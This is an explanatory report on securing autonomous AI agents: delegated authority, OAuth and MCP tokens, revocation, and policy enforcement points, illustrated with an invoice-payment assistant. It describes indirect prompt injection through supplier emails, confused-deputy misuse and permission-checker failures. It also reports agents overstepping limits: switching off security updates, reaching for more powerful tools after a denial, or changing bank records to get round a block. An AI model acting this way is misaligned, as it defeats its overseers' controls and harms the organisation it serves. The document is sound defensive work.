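# Access control, audit logging and security testing for autonomous AI agents

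## What an agent can reach and how that access can be misused

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. A tool is software outside the model, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a payment form. The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests for the outside software to read, write, send or run something. Access control for agents means deciding which of those requests go through, and on whose authority. Audit logging records the requests, and security testers look for ways around the controls before an attacker finds them.

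Agents increasingly change things as well as look them up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Some of these tools read data, some analyse it, and "action" tools alter something outside the agent. Action tools' share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These shares are uncertain because downloads do not show whether anyone ran the tool, and the count excludes tools that companies build for themselves. Most action tools did medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. In Stein's account of risk, the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to go wrong, and its tools determine what happens when it does.

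### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents are built around the same cycle. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains the user's goal, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. Ordinary software runs each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

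Suppose a company's accounts department has an invoice assistant that reads supplier emails, looks up supplier records, prepares payments for a person to release, and sends confirmations. A clerk asks it to deal with the invoices that came in overnight. The model requests the unread emails, which adds their text to its context, the running text it works from. It requests the first supplier's record, compares the invoice with the open order, and sends requests to the payment system to prepare a payment and to the mail system to send a confirmation. The next morning, an invoice quotes an unfamiliar order number, and the model searches two years of old correspondence for an explanation, a search nobody had planned.

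Each of the assistant's tools comes in a narrow version that fits the job and a broad version that is easier to set up:

| Tool | What the task needs | What broad access also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | Messages to the invoice address | Reading salary, legal and personal mail |
| Supplier records | One supplier's bank details and open orders | Copying the whole list, or changing bank details |
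| Payments | Preparing a payment to the account on record | Paying any amount to any account |
| Send email | A confirmation to the supplier's known address | Sending anything the assistant has read to anyone |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote in May 2026, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that handles payments is hard to reconcile with that advice, even if its access is narrow.

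### Older ideas about access

Most of the vocabulary for narrowing access predates language models by decades. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the basic terms for shared computers. It defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. For agents, the term covers any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation gives a principal access to something.

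When a person uses a system through an agent, a valid credential shows which agent is calling but not whether that agent may take a particular action for a particular person, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. For example, a payment system can confirm that a request came from the invoice assistant, but this does not establish that the clerk behind the request had the right to make it. That depends on the grant, which is the part of the clerk's authority that passes to the assistant for the task, under stated conditions.

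Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed eight design principles, two of which recur throughout work on agents. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Its main purpose is to limit damage from accidents and errors, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a customer-support agent with this problem. The agent keeps relying on permissions from start-up after an attacker has taken over one of its components, and so allows access to account functions that should have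 required a fresh check each time.

A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is why security engineers prefer to list what a program may do rather than what it may not. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks legitimate work and draws complaints, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure that such lists did not prevent, in a story he called "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates other programs) that collected statistics about its own use. The company allowed it to write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could save these statistics. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory.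 Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing data was lost.

No component had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. The term "confused deputy" has since been used for a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Adding rules did not help much because, as Hardy recalled, each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a capability that the user had supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

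### Why the fit is poor

Least privilege requires someone to know which permissions a task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions once and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent has only a sentence from the user to work from, and it in effect composes a new program for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues note that wiping the agent's context between tasks and working out fresh permissions would be safe, but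 the agent would lose what it had learned.

Two routes to the same goal can also need different rights. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can prepare a report by processing the records locally or by passing them to an outside service, which discloses them to another company. Permission to cross one boundary does not extend to the next. The invoice assistant may read a supplier's bank details to prepare a payment, but that permission does not allow it to put them in an email. Permission can also end before an action is complete, as when somebody withdraws approval for a message that is still waiting in a queue.

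Complete mediation is difficult in practice because it is hard to find one place where a check can cover everything. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and have to enforce their own limits. The problem also arises when an agent operates a browser by mouse and keyboard, because an administrator who writes a rule about clicks can tell very little about which payments it permits.

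Computer security depends on keeping code, which a machine executes, separate from data, which it only processes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission to the US government from the AI company Perplexity, argue that agents blur this line more severely than earlier computing platforms did. Plain text influences which tools the model calls, so it acts as code, and much of it arrives only while the agent is running. The invoice assistant, for example, receives both the clerk's request and a stranger's email as text in its context. Codex labels each part of a prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but the label only influences the model and does not force it to comply.

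Li and colleagues also raise the issue of speed. Employers give staff enough access on office computers to do serious harm, on the assumption that most people mean well, fear the consequences and act slowly. An agent can use the same access much faster than a person can.

Training the model to refuse actions it shouldn't take helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate gatekeeper gets wrong. Surapani and colleagues would therefore treat the model's output as a proposal and have a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model, allow or block each tool call. This is possible because the model only requests actions, so the component can check each request before other software carries it out.

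### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is an attack that exploits the mixing of instructions and data. In direct prompt injection, the user writes text meant to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent places instructions in content it will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it acts against its user's wishes. Surapani and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating indirect injection. The US standards agency NIST calls the variety that leads an agent to take harmful actions "agent hijacking".

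Surapani and colleagues describe a case similar to the invoice assistant. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without stating that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service correctly authenticates the finance agent but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request. The problem is the same as with Hardy's compiler, here with the company's authority used on a target chosen by an outsider.

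*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that prompt injection lacks the cure available for SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database query. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models offer no equivalent, because they only predict the next token, or fragment of text. David C calls them "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

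The post also passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is attractive but too strict for the invoice assistant. Suppliers have no right to prepare payments in the company's system, so an assistant that had just read a supplier's email could not do its job of preparing them. A workable design has to be finer-grained. For example, it might take the invoice number and amount from the email, but the bank account only from the company's own records.

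An agent needs to follow some instructions in outside text. It learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, and when summarising a GitLab issue it may sensibly follow a reference to a second issue. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustment from attack by the scope of the change and the provenance of the text that caused it, meaning where the text came from and what has happened to it since.

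### Three sources of harm

Outside attackers get the most attention as a source of misuse. An attacker might write the content an agent reads, supply one of its components, or intercept its network traffic. For the invoice assistant, the obvious attacker is a fraudster posing as a supplier. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of an injection depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, not on how clever the text is. This is a strong reason to limit what the payment tool can do, even where filters on incoming mail seem to work well.

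Harm can also come from a user who exceeds their own rights. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company machines. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A clerk who may prepare payments of up to £5,000 could likewise ask an invoice assistant that runs with the finance director's limit to prepare one for £50,000. Screening supplier emails would not prevent this. The system has to check the request against the clerk's rights instead of the assistant's.

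An agent can cause harm without an adversary. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists this as a separate category, in which a model that nobody has tampered with still threatens a system's security, for example by pursuing a goal in a way its users did not intend. The Australian guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Routine errors matter at least as much. Li and colleagues note that an agent recovering from a failure may repeat an action, which for the invoice assistant could mean paying the same bill twice. Identity checks and scans for hostile text would not catch this error.

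### Where a control can sit

The earliest controls apply before the assistant reads a message. Software between the mailbox and the model can hold back messages from unknown senders and mark the rest as coming from outside. This reduces exposure to fraudsters but does little to stop a clerk from exceeding their authority or to prevent a duplicate payment.

The next check comes before the agent acts, when an enforcement point can compare each proposed payment with the clerk's limit, the account on record and the list of bills already paid. This check works regardless of what led the model to make the call, so David C puts more weight on fixed limits to a system's actions than on keeping malicious content away from the model. However, the check would still allow a payment of a plausible amount to the right account for goods that never arrived.

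A third control can check data before it leaves the company. If the assistant is allowed to read one supplier's prices and to email another supplier, a control that checks each tool call separately will pass both, even if the email contains those prices. To catch this, the control must check where the message's contents came from as well as where they are going.

The last place to catch misuse is in the log afterwards. A log cannot reverse a payment, but it can expose an attack in preparation, since attackers usually have to refine their attempts and refused tool calls may show them doing so. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenario of a procurement agent, an attacker uses the agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every entry carries the agent's trusted name. So an entry for the invoice assistant would need to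 identify the clerk who set the task and the emails the model had read before it requested the payment.

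## Identity and delegated authority

The payment system can record which clerk was behind a payment only if it received the clerk's identity with the request. That depends on which credentials the assistant presented. A credential is anything a program uses to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, key or token.

### Whose login the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's login. The clerk gives the invoice assistant a password, or runs it on an office computer under the clerk's own account. The assistant can then do everything the clerk can, most of which has nothing to do with invoices, and the payment system records its actions as the clerk's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on comments from industry, describes this as a common pattern, despite decades of warnings against sharing passwords. Sharing a login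 does the most damage where an organisation needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from credibly denying a transaction. If the clerk denies having prepared a payment, the records cannot show whether the clerk or the assistant did it. Shops and banks have the same problem with their customers' agents, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password may look just like the customer.

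A shared service account belongs to software instead of a person, and several agents use it. Its permissions must cover whatever any of them might need for any user, which makes every agent on the account a potential confused deputy. The audit log shows the account's name, but not which agent used it or for whom. Microsoft added in July 2026 guidance that shared secrets make revocation slow and incomplete, since an administrator cannot cut off one misbehaving agent without changing the secret for all of them.

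NIST and Microsoft both recommend giving an agent its own identity and linking it to the user it acts for, so that each request identifies both. For example, when an assistant makes a payment for a clerk, the payment system can check both of their limits, the record shows that the assistant acted for that clerk, and an administrator can disable the assistant without locking the clerk out. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable, with a named human owner, and putting time limits on its permissions instead of creating a new identity for every task.

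Using two identities takes more work because every system the agent calls has to handle both. Many teams also never decide which arrangement they are using. Microsoft describes investigations that stall despite having logs, because nobody had decided whether the agent was acting under its own authority, the user's, or a mixture of the two.

### How a token is issued and checked

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that represents the grant. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for tools reached over the web. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), dated 28 July, contains the current rules. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

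Three pieces of software take part. The client makes tool calls for the agent, the MCP server provides the tool, and an authorisation server deals with the user and issues tokens. Suppose the invoice assistant needs to prepare a payment and has no token yet:

1. The client sends its request, and the payment server rejects it. The reply tells the client where to find the right authorisation server and should also list the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as "prepare payments".
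2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably with a web address that holds a description of the client. It then opens the clerk's browser there, stating which scopes it wants and which server it wants to use them on.
3. The clerk logs in to the authorisation server and consents. The assistant never handles the password. The browser brings back a one-time code.
4. The client checks that the code came from the authorisation server it started with, then exchanges it for an access token. To do so it must supply a secret value that it generated earlier, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it. The authorisation server sets the token's scope and expiry, here fifteen minutes.
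5. The client presents the token with every request. It must put the token in a header and never in the web address.
6. The payment server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, covers the action and was meant for this particular server. If the scope is too narrow, the reply should list what is missing, and the client can go back to the clerk for more.

Checking which server a token was meant for is especially useful with agents, because they deal with many servers of uneven quality. Suppose the assistant also uses a currency converter that an attacker has taken over. The attacker can copy the token the assistant sends to the converter, but the payment server must reject it because it was issued for the converter. The Model Context Protocol also forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. If the payment server needs to call the bank, it must get its own token, so the bank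 can see who is calling.

### Where MCP's rules leave gaps

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine should not use MCP's authorisation procedure and should instead take credentials from their local environment, often from a key in a settings file. Older web servers are another weak point, and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warns that they may not have kept up with the changes. The July revision, for example, required clients to keep separate credentials for each authorisation server and never reuse them with another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six such refinements and notes that none was new to OAuth.

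The procedure for requesting more permissions works against least privilege. When a client needs another permission, it requests all its earlier ones again along with the new one, to keep the access it still needs. An assistant that starts by reading invoices, then adds payments, then adds outgoing email will end up with a token for all three. Microsoft recommends returning to a minimal set of permissions when a task ends. An organisation that uses MCP has to arrange this itself, for instance by starting each batch of invoices with a new, narrow token.

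An access token's expiry time can also mislead, because the authorisation server may issue a refresh token, which lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Tabata regards refresh tokens as important for long tasks, and an assistant that works overnight would probably need something similar. But a fifteen-minute access token with a refresh token that lasts three months in effect gives the client three months of access.

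Asking the clerk each time also has a drawback, because people who have to click "allow" all day to keep working stop reading what they allow. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person approves one.

*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) acknowledges that MCP assumes a person is approving access in a browser. More and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for a user who is absent, or give narrower authority to sub-agents that do part of the task. MCP does not yet have a standard way to recognise these agents.

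### Workload identity

The clerk's consent does not prove that the program asking for a token is the invoice assistant. Programs have traditionally proved their identity with a stored key, and anyone who copies the key can impersonate the program. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) replaces the stored key with an identity that the infrastructure issues, so nobody has to keep a permanent secret in a file. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, which are running pieces of software. A companion program, SPIRE, first examines the workload, a step called attestation. It might check which machine the workload is on and which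 program file started it. If the facts match what an administrator has registered, SPIRE gives the workload a short-lived certificate or signed token containing its name, and replaces it before it expires.

SPIFFE is therefore a good way to identify which program is calling. It does not establish which clerk the program is working for or how much it may pay, so an organisation still needs OAuth or something like it. Attestation also covers only the software, not the text the model has read, so the invoice assistant keeps the same valid identity after it opens a fraudster's email.

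SpruceID (2026), an identity company, would go further and attach both identity and permissions to the environment in which the agent runs, the way cloud systems already allocate storage and network access. This suits agents in a data centre better than agents on a clerk's laptop, which share their environment with everything else the clerk does.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects a token by tying it to a private key that stays with the client. The client uses the key to sign a proof for each request, which a thief who has only the token cannot do. Soria Parra and Delimarsky plan to finalise DPoP for MCP and to define a path for agent identity and delegation. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens.

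Standards bodies are still working on many questions of agent identity and delegated authority. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks how identifying agents affects the people behind them. Naming the person behind an agent in a request helps accountability, but it also reveals that person's identity to every service that handles the request.

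### Two rules of delegation

Once a system knows the user and the agent, it has to work out what the agent may do. Surapani and colleagues treat authority as layered. A user may ask for something that the operator, the organisation running the agent, prohibits. The operator may also provide a tool that this particular user has no right to use. The agent's effective authority is therefore the intersection of what the user may do, what the operator allows the agent to do, and what the grant for this task covers:

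effective authority = user's rights ∩ operator's policy ∩ grant

The other rule is that an agent may delegate only a subset of its own authority, and the same limit applies to every further delegation.

In the invoice example, the clerk starts the assistant at 09:00 and gives it fifteen minutes. At 09:10 the assistant finds an unfamiliar order number and starts a sub-agent to search old correspondence.

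| | Clerk's rights | Company's policy for the assistant | Grant for this task | Assistant's effective authority | Sub-agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier correspondence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare a payment | Up to £5,000 | Up to £2,000 | Up to £3,000 | Up to £2,000 | No |
| Change supplier records | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Period | Working hours | Any time | 09:00 to 09:15 | 09:00 to 09:15 | 09:10 to 09:15 |

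The clerk would let the assistant prepare payments of up to £3,000, but the company's lower limit applies. A bill for £4,500 goes back to the clerk, who can prepare the payment by hand. If the sub-agent requests fifteen minutes of access, it gets five, because the assistant has only five left.

If the sub-agent finds an old email containing planted instructions to pay someone, it cannot prepare the payment, but it can include the instructions in its report to the assistant, which can prepare payments. Narrowing the sub-agent's authority limits what it does directly, but not what its output might lead the assistant to do.

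The table also doesn't specify whether the £2,000 limit applies to each payment or to the total. If it applies to each payment, a hijacked assistant could prepare thirty payments of £1,900 in its fifteen minutes without breaking any rule. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a session history and a budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two requests for £1,500 could arrive together and each pass a check against the same £2,000 budget, bringing the total to £3,000.

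### Putting the rules into tokens

An ordinary OAuth scope is a fixed label, such as "prepare payments", and cannot specify an amount. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a client request more specific permission, such as for payments to a given supplier up to a given sum. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the details of the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents, so that each step can narrow that authorisation.

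Some research systems build the narrowing into the token cryptographically. Zhou and Zhang cite CAPMAS, which uses tokens called macaroons. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but no holder can remove them. The assistant could add "read only" and "expires 09:15" to its own token and hand the result to the sub-agent without contacting the authorisation server.

This cryptography guarantees that the sub-agent's authority is no wider than the assistant's, but it cannot guarantee that the assistant's authority was appropriate. In several of these systems, a language model chooses the scope by comparing the task description with the available permissions. If it chooses too broad a scope at the top of the delegation chain, the agents below can also receive too much authority, and every signature will still be valid.

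### Taking authority back

Revocation means ending a grant before it expires. If a manager suspects fraud and revokes the assistant's grant at 09:11, some of the activity it authorized may still continue.

The payment server may continue to accept the token after the revocation, because many servers check a token by verifying its signature, without contacting the authorisation server that issued it. The assistant could then go on preparing payments until 09:15. Checking every request with the authorisation server would prevent this and satisfy Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to remembered permissions, but it delays each call, and requests fail when the authorisation server is down. The usual compromise is a short expiry, which helps only if the manager's action also cancels the refresh token.

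Payments that the assistant prepared at 09:03 are still waiting for a person to release them. If the grant had expired at 09:15, these payments would still be legitimate, because the assistant had the right to prepare them at the time. If the grant was revoked for suspected fraud, nobody should release them without first reviewing them. The payment system can treat the two cases differently only if it stores a reference to the grant with each queued payment and checks that grant again at release.

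The sub-agent has its own token and may still be reading. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plan, so the system needs a record of who delegated what to whom. If two clerks share a search agent, revoking one clerk's delegation should not interrupt the other's work. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, represents delegations as a graph and revokes individual links, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation still leads to it.

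Information is even harder to take back. After the assistant loses access to a supplier's bank details, any cached copy remains, as do the details in the assistant's context. The system can delete both if it tracked where the copies went, but it can't recover anything that has already left the company.

Revoking access is more urgent for agents because they work quickly. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) found calls for "machine-speed revocation", unique credentials and scoped authorisation among the responses to NIST's request for information on agent security. Microsoft's advice is more mundane and probably more useful to most organisations. It recommends building a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and rehearsing its use. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

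### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent cannot leak a credential it never holds. An intermediary between the agent and the service can store the password or token instead. When the agent requests an action, the intermediary adds the credential and forwards the request. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which handles an agent's requests during a session without exposing reusable credentials to it. If the invoice assistant's payment token is never in the model's context, an attacker who hijacks the assistant cannot make it reveal the token, and the token will not appear in a transcript of the conversation.

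But the attacker may not need the token, because the hijacked assistant still has an open session with the intermediary and can ask it to prepare a payment to the wrong supplier. The intermediary receives a valid request from the right agent and adds the credential. DPoP has the same limit, since the legitimate client signs the model's requests regardless of what prompted them. Both measures stop an attacker from using the credential elsewhere or after the session ends, which is valuable because stolen long-lived tokens have caused many serious breaches. Rules on individual calls are needed to address misuse within the session.

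An intermediary can offer stronger protection if it ties each approval to one operation. In SUDP, also covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only the operation that matches. A hijacked assistant could not change the account number after the clerk had approved a payment, but it could still submit the wrong payment for approval, and the clerk would have to notice.

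The agent can also get around an intermediary by asking the user for the secret. MCP's elicitation feature is a way to request more information from the user partway through a task. It is useful for resolving an ambiguous invoice, but NIST warns that it could also be used to collect a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol's guidance warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

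### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The candidate standards in the concept paper by Booth and colleagues include OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts. The paper suggests studying agents that help office staff, handle security work, or write and deploy software.

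Most of the paper consists of questions. Some are about identity, such as whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or change with the task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The questions about authorisation are harder. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and whether a user may see an answer that the agent has assembled from sources of differing sensitivity. They also ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation in the record, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. SPIFFE and OAuth help a lot with the identity questions but much less with least privilege, because someone still has to decide what the token should allow.

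The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The password-manager company 1Password argued in its response that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including enrolment and attestation as well as authentication (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*). SpruceID proposed that an agent that needs more access than its current grant allows should send a request to a human or another authorised agent. The request should make sense on its own, so the reviewer can deal with it later without having followed the task. That would suit the overnight invoice run better than a browser prompt, but it is unclear who would limit a second agent that can approve requests.

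NIST's August post drew on the comments to list practices that organisations should stop: sharing credentials, relying on long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts and depending too much on human approval. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet published the project description or the practice guide. The concept paper limits the initial work to agents inside an organisation, so if suppliers begin sending invoices through their own agents, the first guide will not cover how the invoice assistant should identify them.

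## Checking each action against a permission policy

A token can establish that the invoice assistant acts for the clerk and may prepare payments. The policy enforcement point, which is outside the model, must still check whether a particular payment to a particular account falls within that permission. It does this by applying a policy, usually a set of rules that ordinary software evaluates the same way every time.

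### One call allowed, one denied

Suppose the clerk's grant lets the assistant prepare payments of up to £2,000 each, but only against open orders and only to accounts on record. At 09:06 the model requests a payment for an ordinary invoice. At 09:08 it reads an email saying that another supplier has changed banks and requests a payment to the new account.

| | Call at 09:06 | Call at 09:08 |
|---|---|---|
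| Who asks | Invoice assistant | Invoice assistant |
| For whom | The clerk | The clerk |
| Operation | Prepare a payment | Prepare a payment |
| Object | Open order from supplier A | Open order from supplier B |
| Arguments | £1,840 to the account on record | £1,200 to an account quoted in an email |
| Grant | Valid until 09:15 | Valid until 09:15 |
| Decision | Allowed | Denied |

The enforcement point intercepts each call before it reaches the payment system. It verifies the token, confirms that nobody has revoked the grant, and looks up the order. It then compares the amount with the limit and the account with the supplier's record. The 09:06 call meets every condition, so the payment system receives it. The account in the 09:08 call doesn't match the supplier's record, so the model gets an error message instead of a result and can move on to the next invoice or tell the clerk about the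 problem.

The enforcement point has to fetch the account number from the company's records itself. If it relied on the model for that number, an email that caused the model to supply a wrong one would also defeat the check. Surapani and colleagues raise this as a general problem with rules that depend on facts about a request, because those facts may come from the agent's own model.

A denial can also push an agent towards riskier tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool than they needed, and did so substantially more often after a tool had failed. A model may well react to a denial the same way. After the 09:08 refusal, for example, the assistant might try to change supplier B's bank details and then pay the "account on record", so the policy has to block that route too.

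Training can reduce this tendency. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority each task needed. In a 400-task test, the rate at which it exceeded that authority fell by 6.99 percentage points. They conclude that such training adds a layer of control but does not replace permission checks and sandboxing.

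### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point: beside the model, in the software that runs the agent loop, in a wrapper around each tool, at a gateway in front of the tool servers, in the operating system, and inside the service that carries out the action. A check near the model has the most information about the task, but it misses calls to any tool the agent can reach by another path. A check inside the payment service covers every payment, but it often has only a credential and no record of what the clerk asked for. They therefore recommend checks at several layers.

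Amazon, Google and Microsoft already let their cloud customers restrict which kinds of tool an agent may call. Surapani and colleagues note that these controls don't link a call to the user task meant to justify it.

### Role, attribute and task rules

Role-based rules attach permissions to a job. They are easy to administer, but an agent in the finance role gets every permission finance staff need, which is far more than it needs to handle one batch of invoices. Attribute-based rules evaluate facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. The rule that stopped the 09:08 payment was attribute-based. Task-based rules grant the permissions that one task requires. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines a task's authorisation as the set of tool-and-operation pairs it needs, valid only while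 the task lasts.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much task-based rules reduce an agent's permissions beyond role-based rules. The dataset contained 600 written tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of fifteen permissions it needed. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and compared each method with an agent that held all fifteen. On 100 test tasks, limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's required permissions from its description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

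However, 23% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a system for live use should keep this below 10%, and no setting met that limit. The 84.4% figure also includes permissions the system removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. I think the result is good evidence that roles are too broad, but weaker evidence that a model can replace them on its own.

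Noyan also tested bans on risky combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task. While the task classifier was working, these bans never took effect. With the classifier bypassed, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but the ban removed it because the department held both. Refusing the second permission only after an agent has used the first should allow most of these tasks, though Noyan did not test it.

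*AgentGuard*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), can apply rules to a sequence of calls in this way. A developer adds about ten lines of code to an agent, which sends each tool call to a central server for a decision. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and the session's history. For example, a company could block email to new addresses once the assistant has opened a supplier's bank details. The server can decide by fixed rules, consult a language model or ask a person. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of how well AgentGuard stops attacks.

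These approaches work best together. A role can set the outer limit, the task can narrow it, and attributes can settle each call.

### Who writes the rules

A hostile email cannot change handwritten rules, but these rules often block legitimate work that their writers did not anticipate. Noyan tried a version of the combination bans without exceptions for particular departments. It took effect on seven of the 100 test tasks, and in six of those it removed a permission that the classifier had correctly granted. Some of the six were finance tasks, and finance staff in the invented company had good reason to send database figures to outside auditors.

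Nobody can write rules in advance for every request a clerk might type, so many designers use a language model to write rules for each task or to judge each call directly. Coding agents now offer an automatic mode in which a separate model, the permission checker, approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The checkers also blocked legitimate actions, and there was no statistically significant evidence that they could tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

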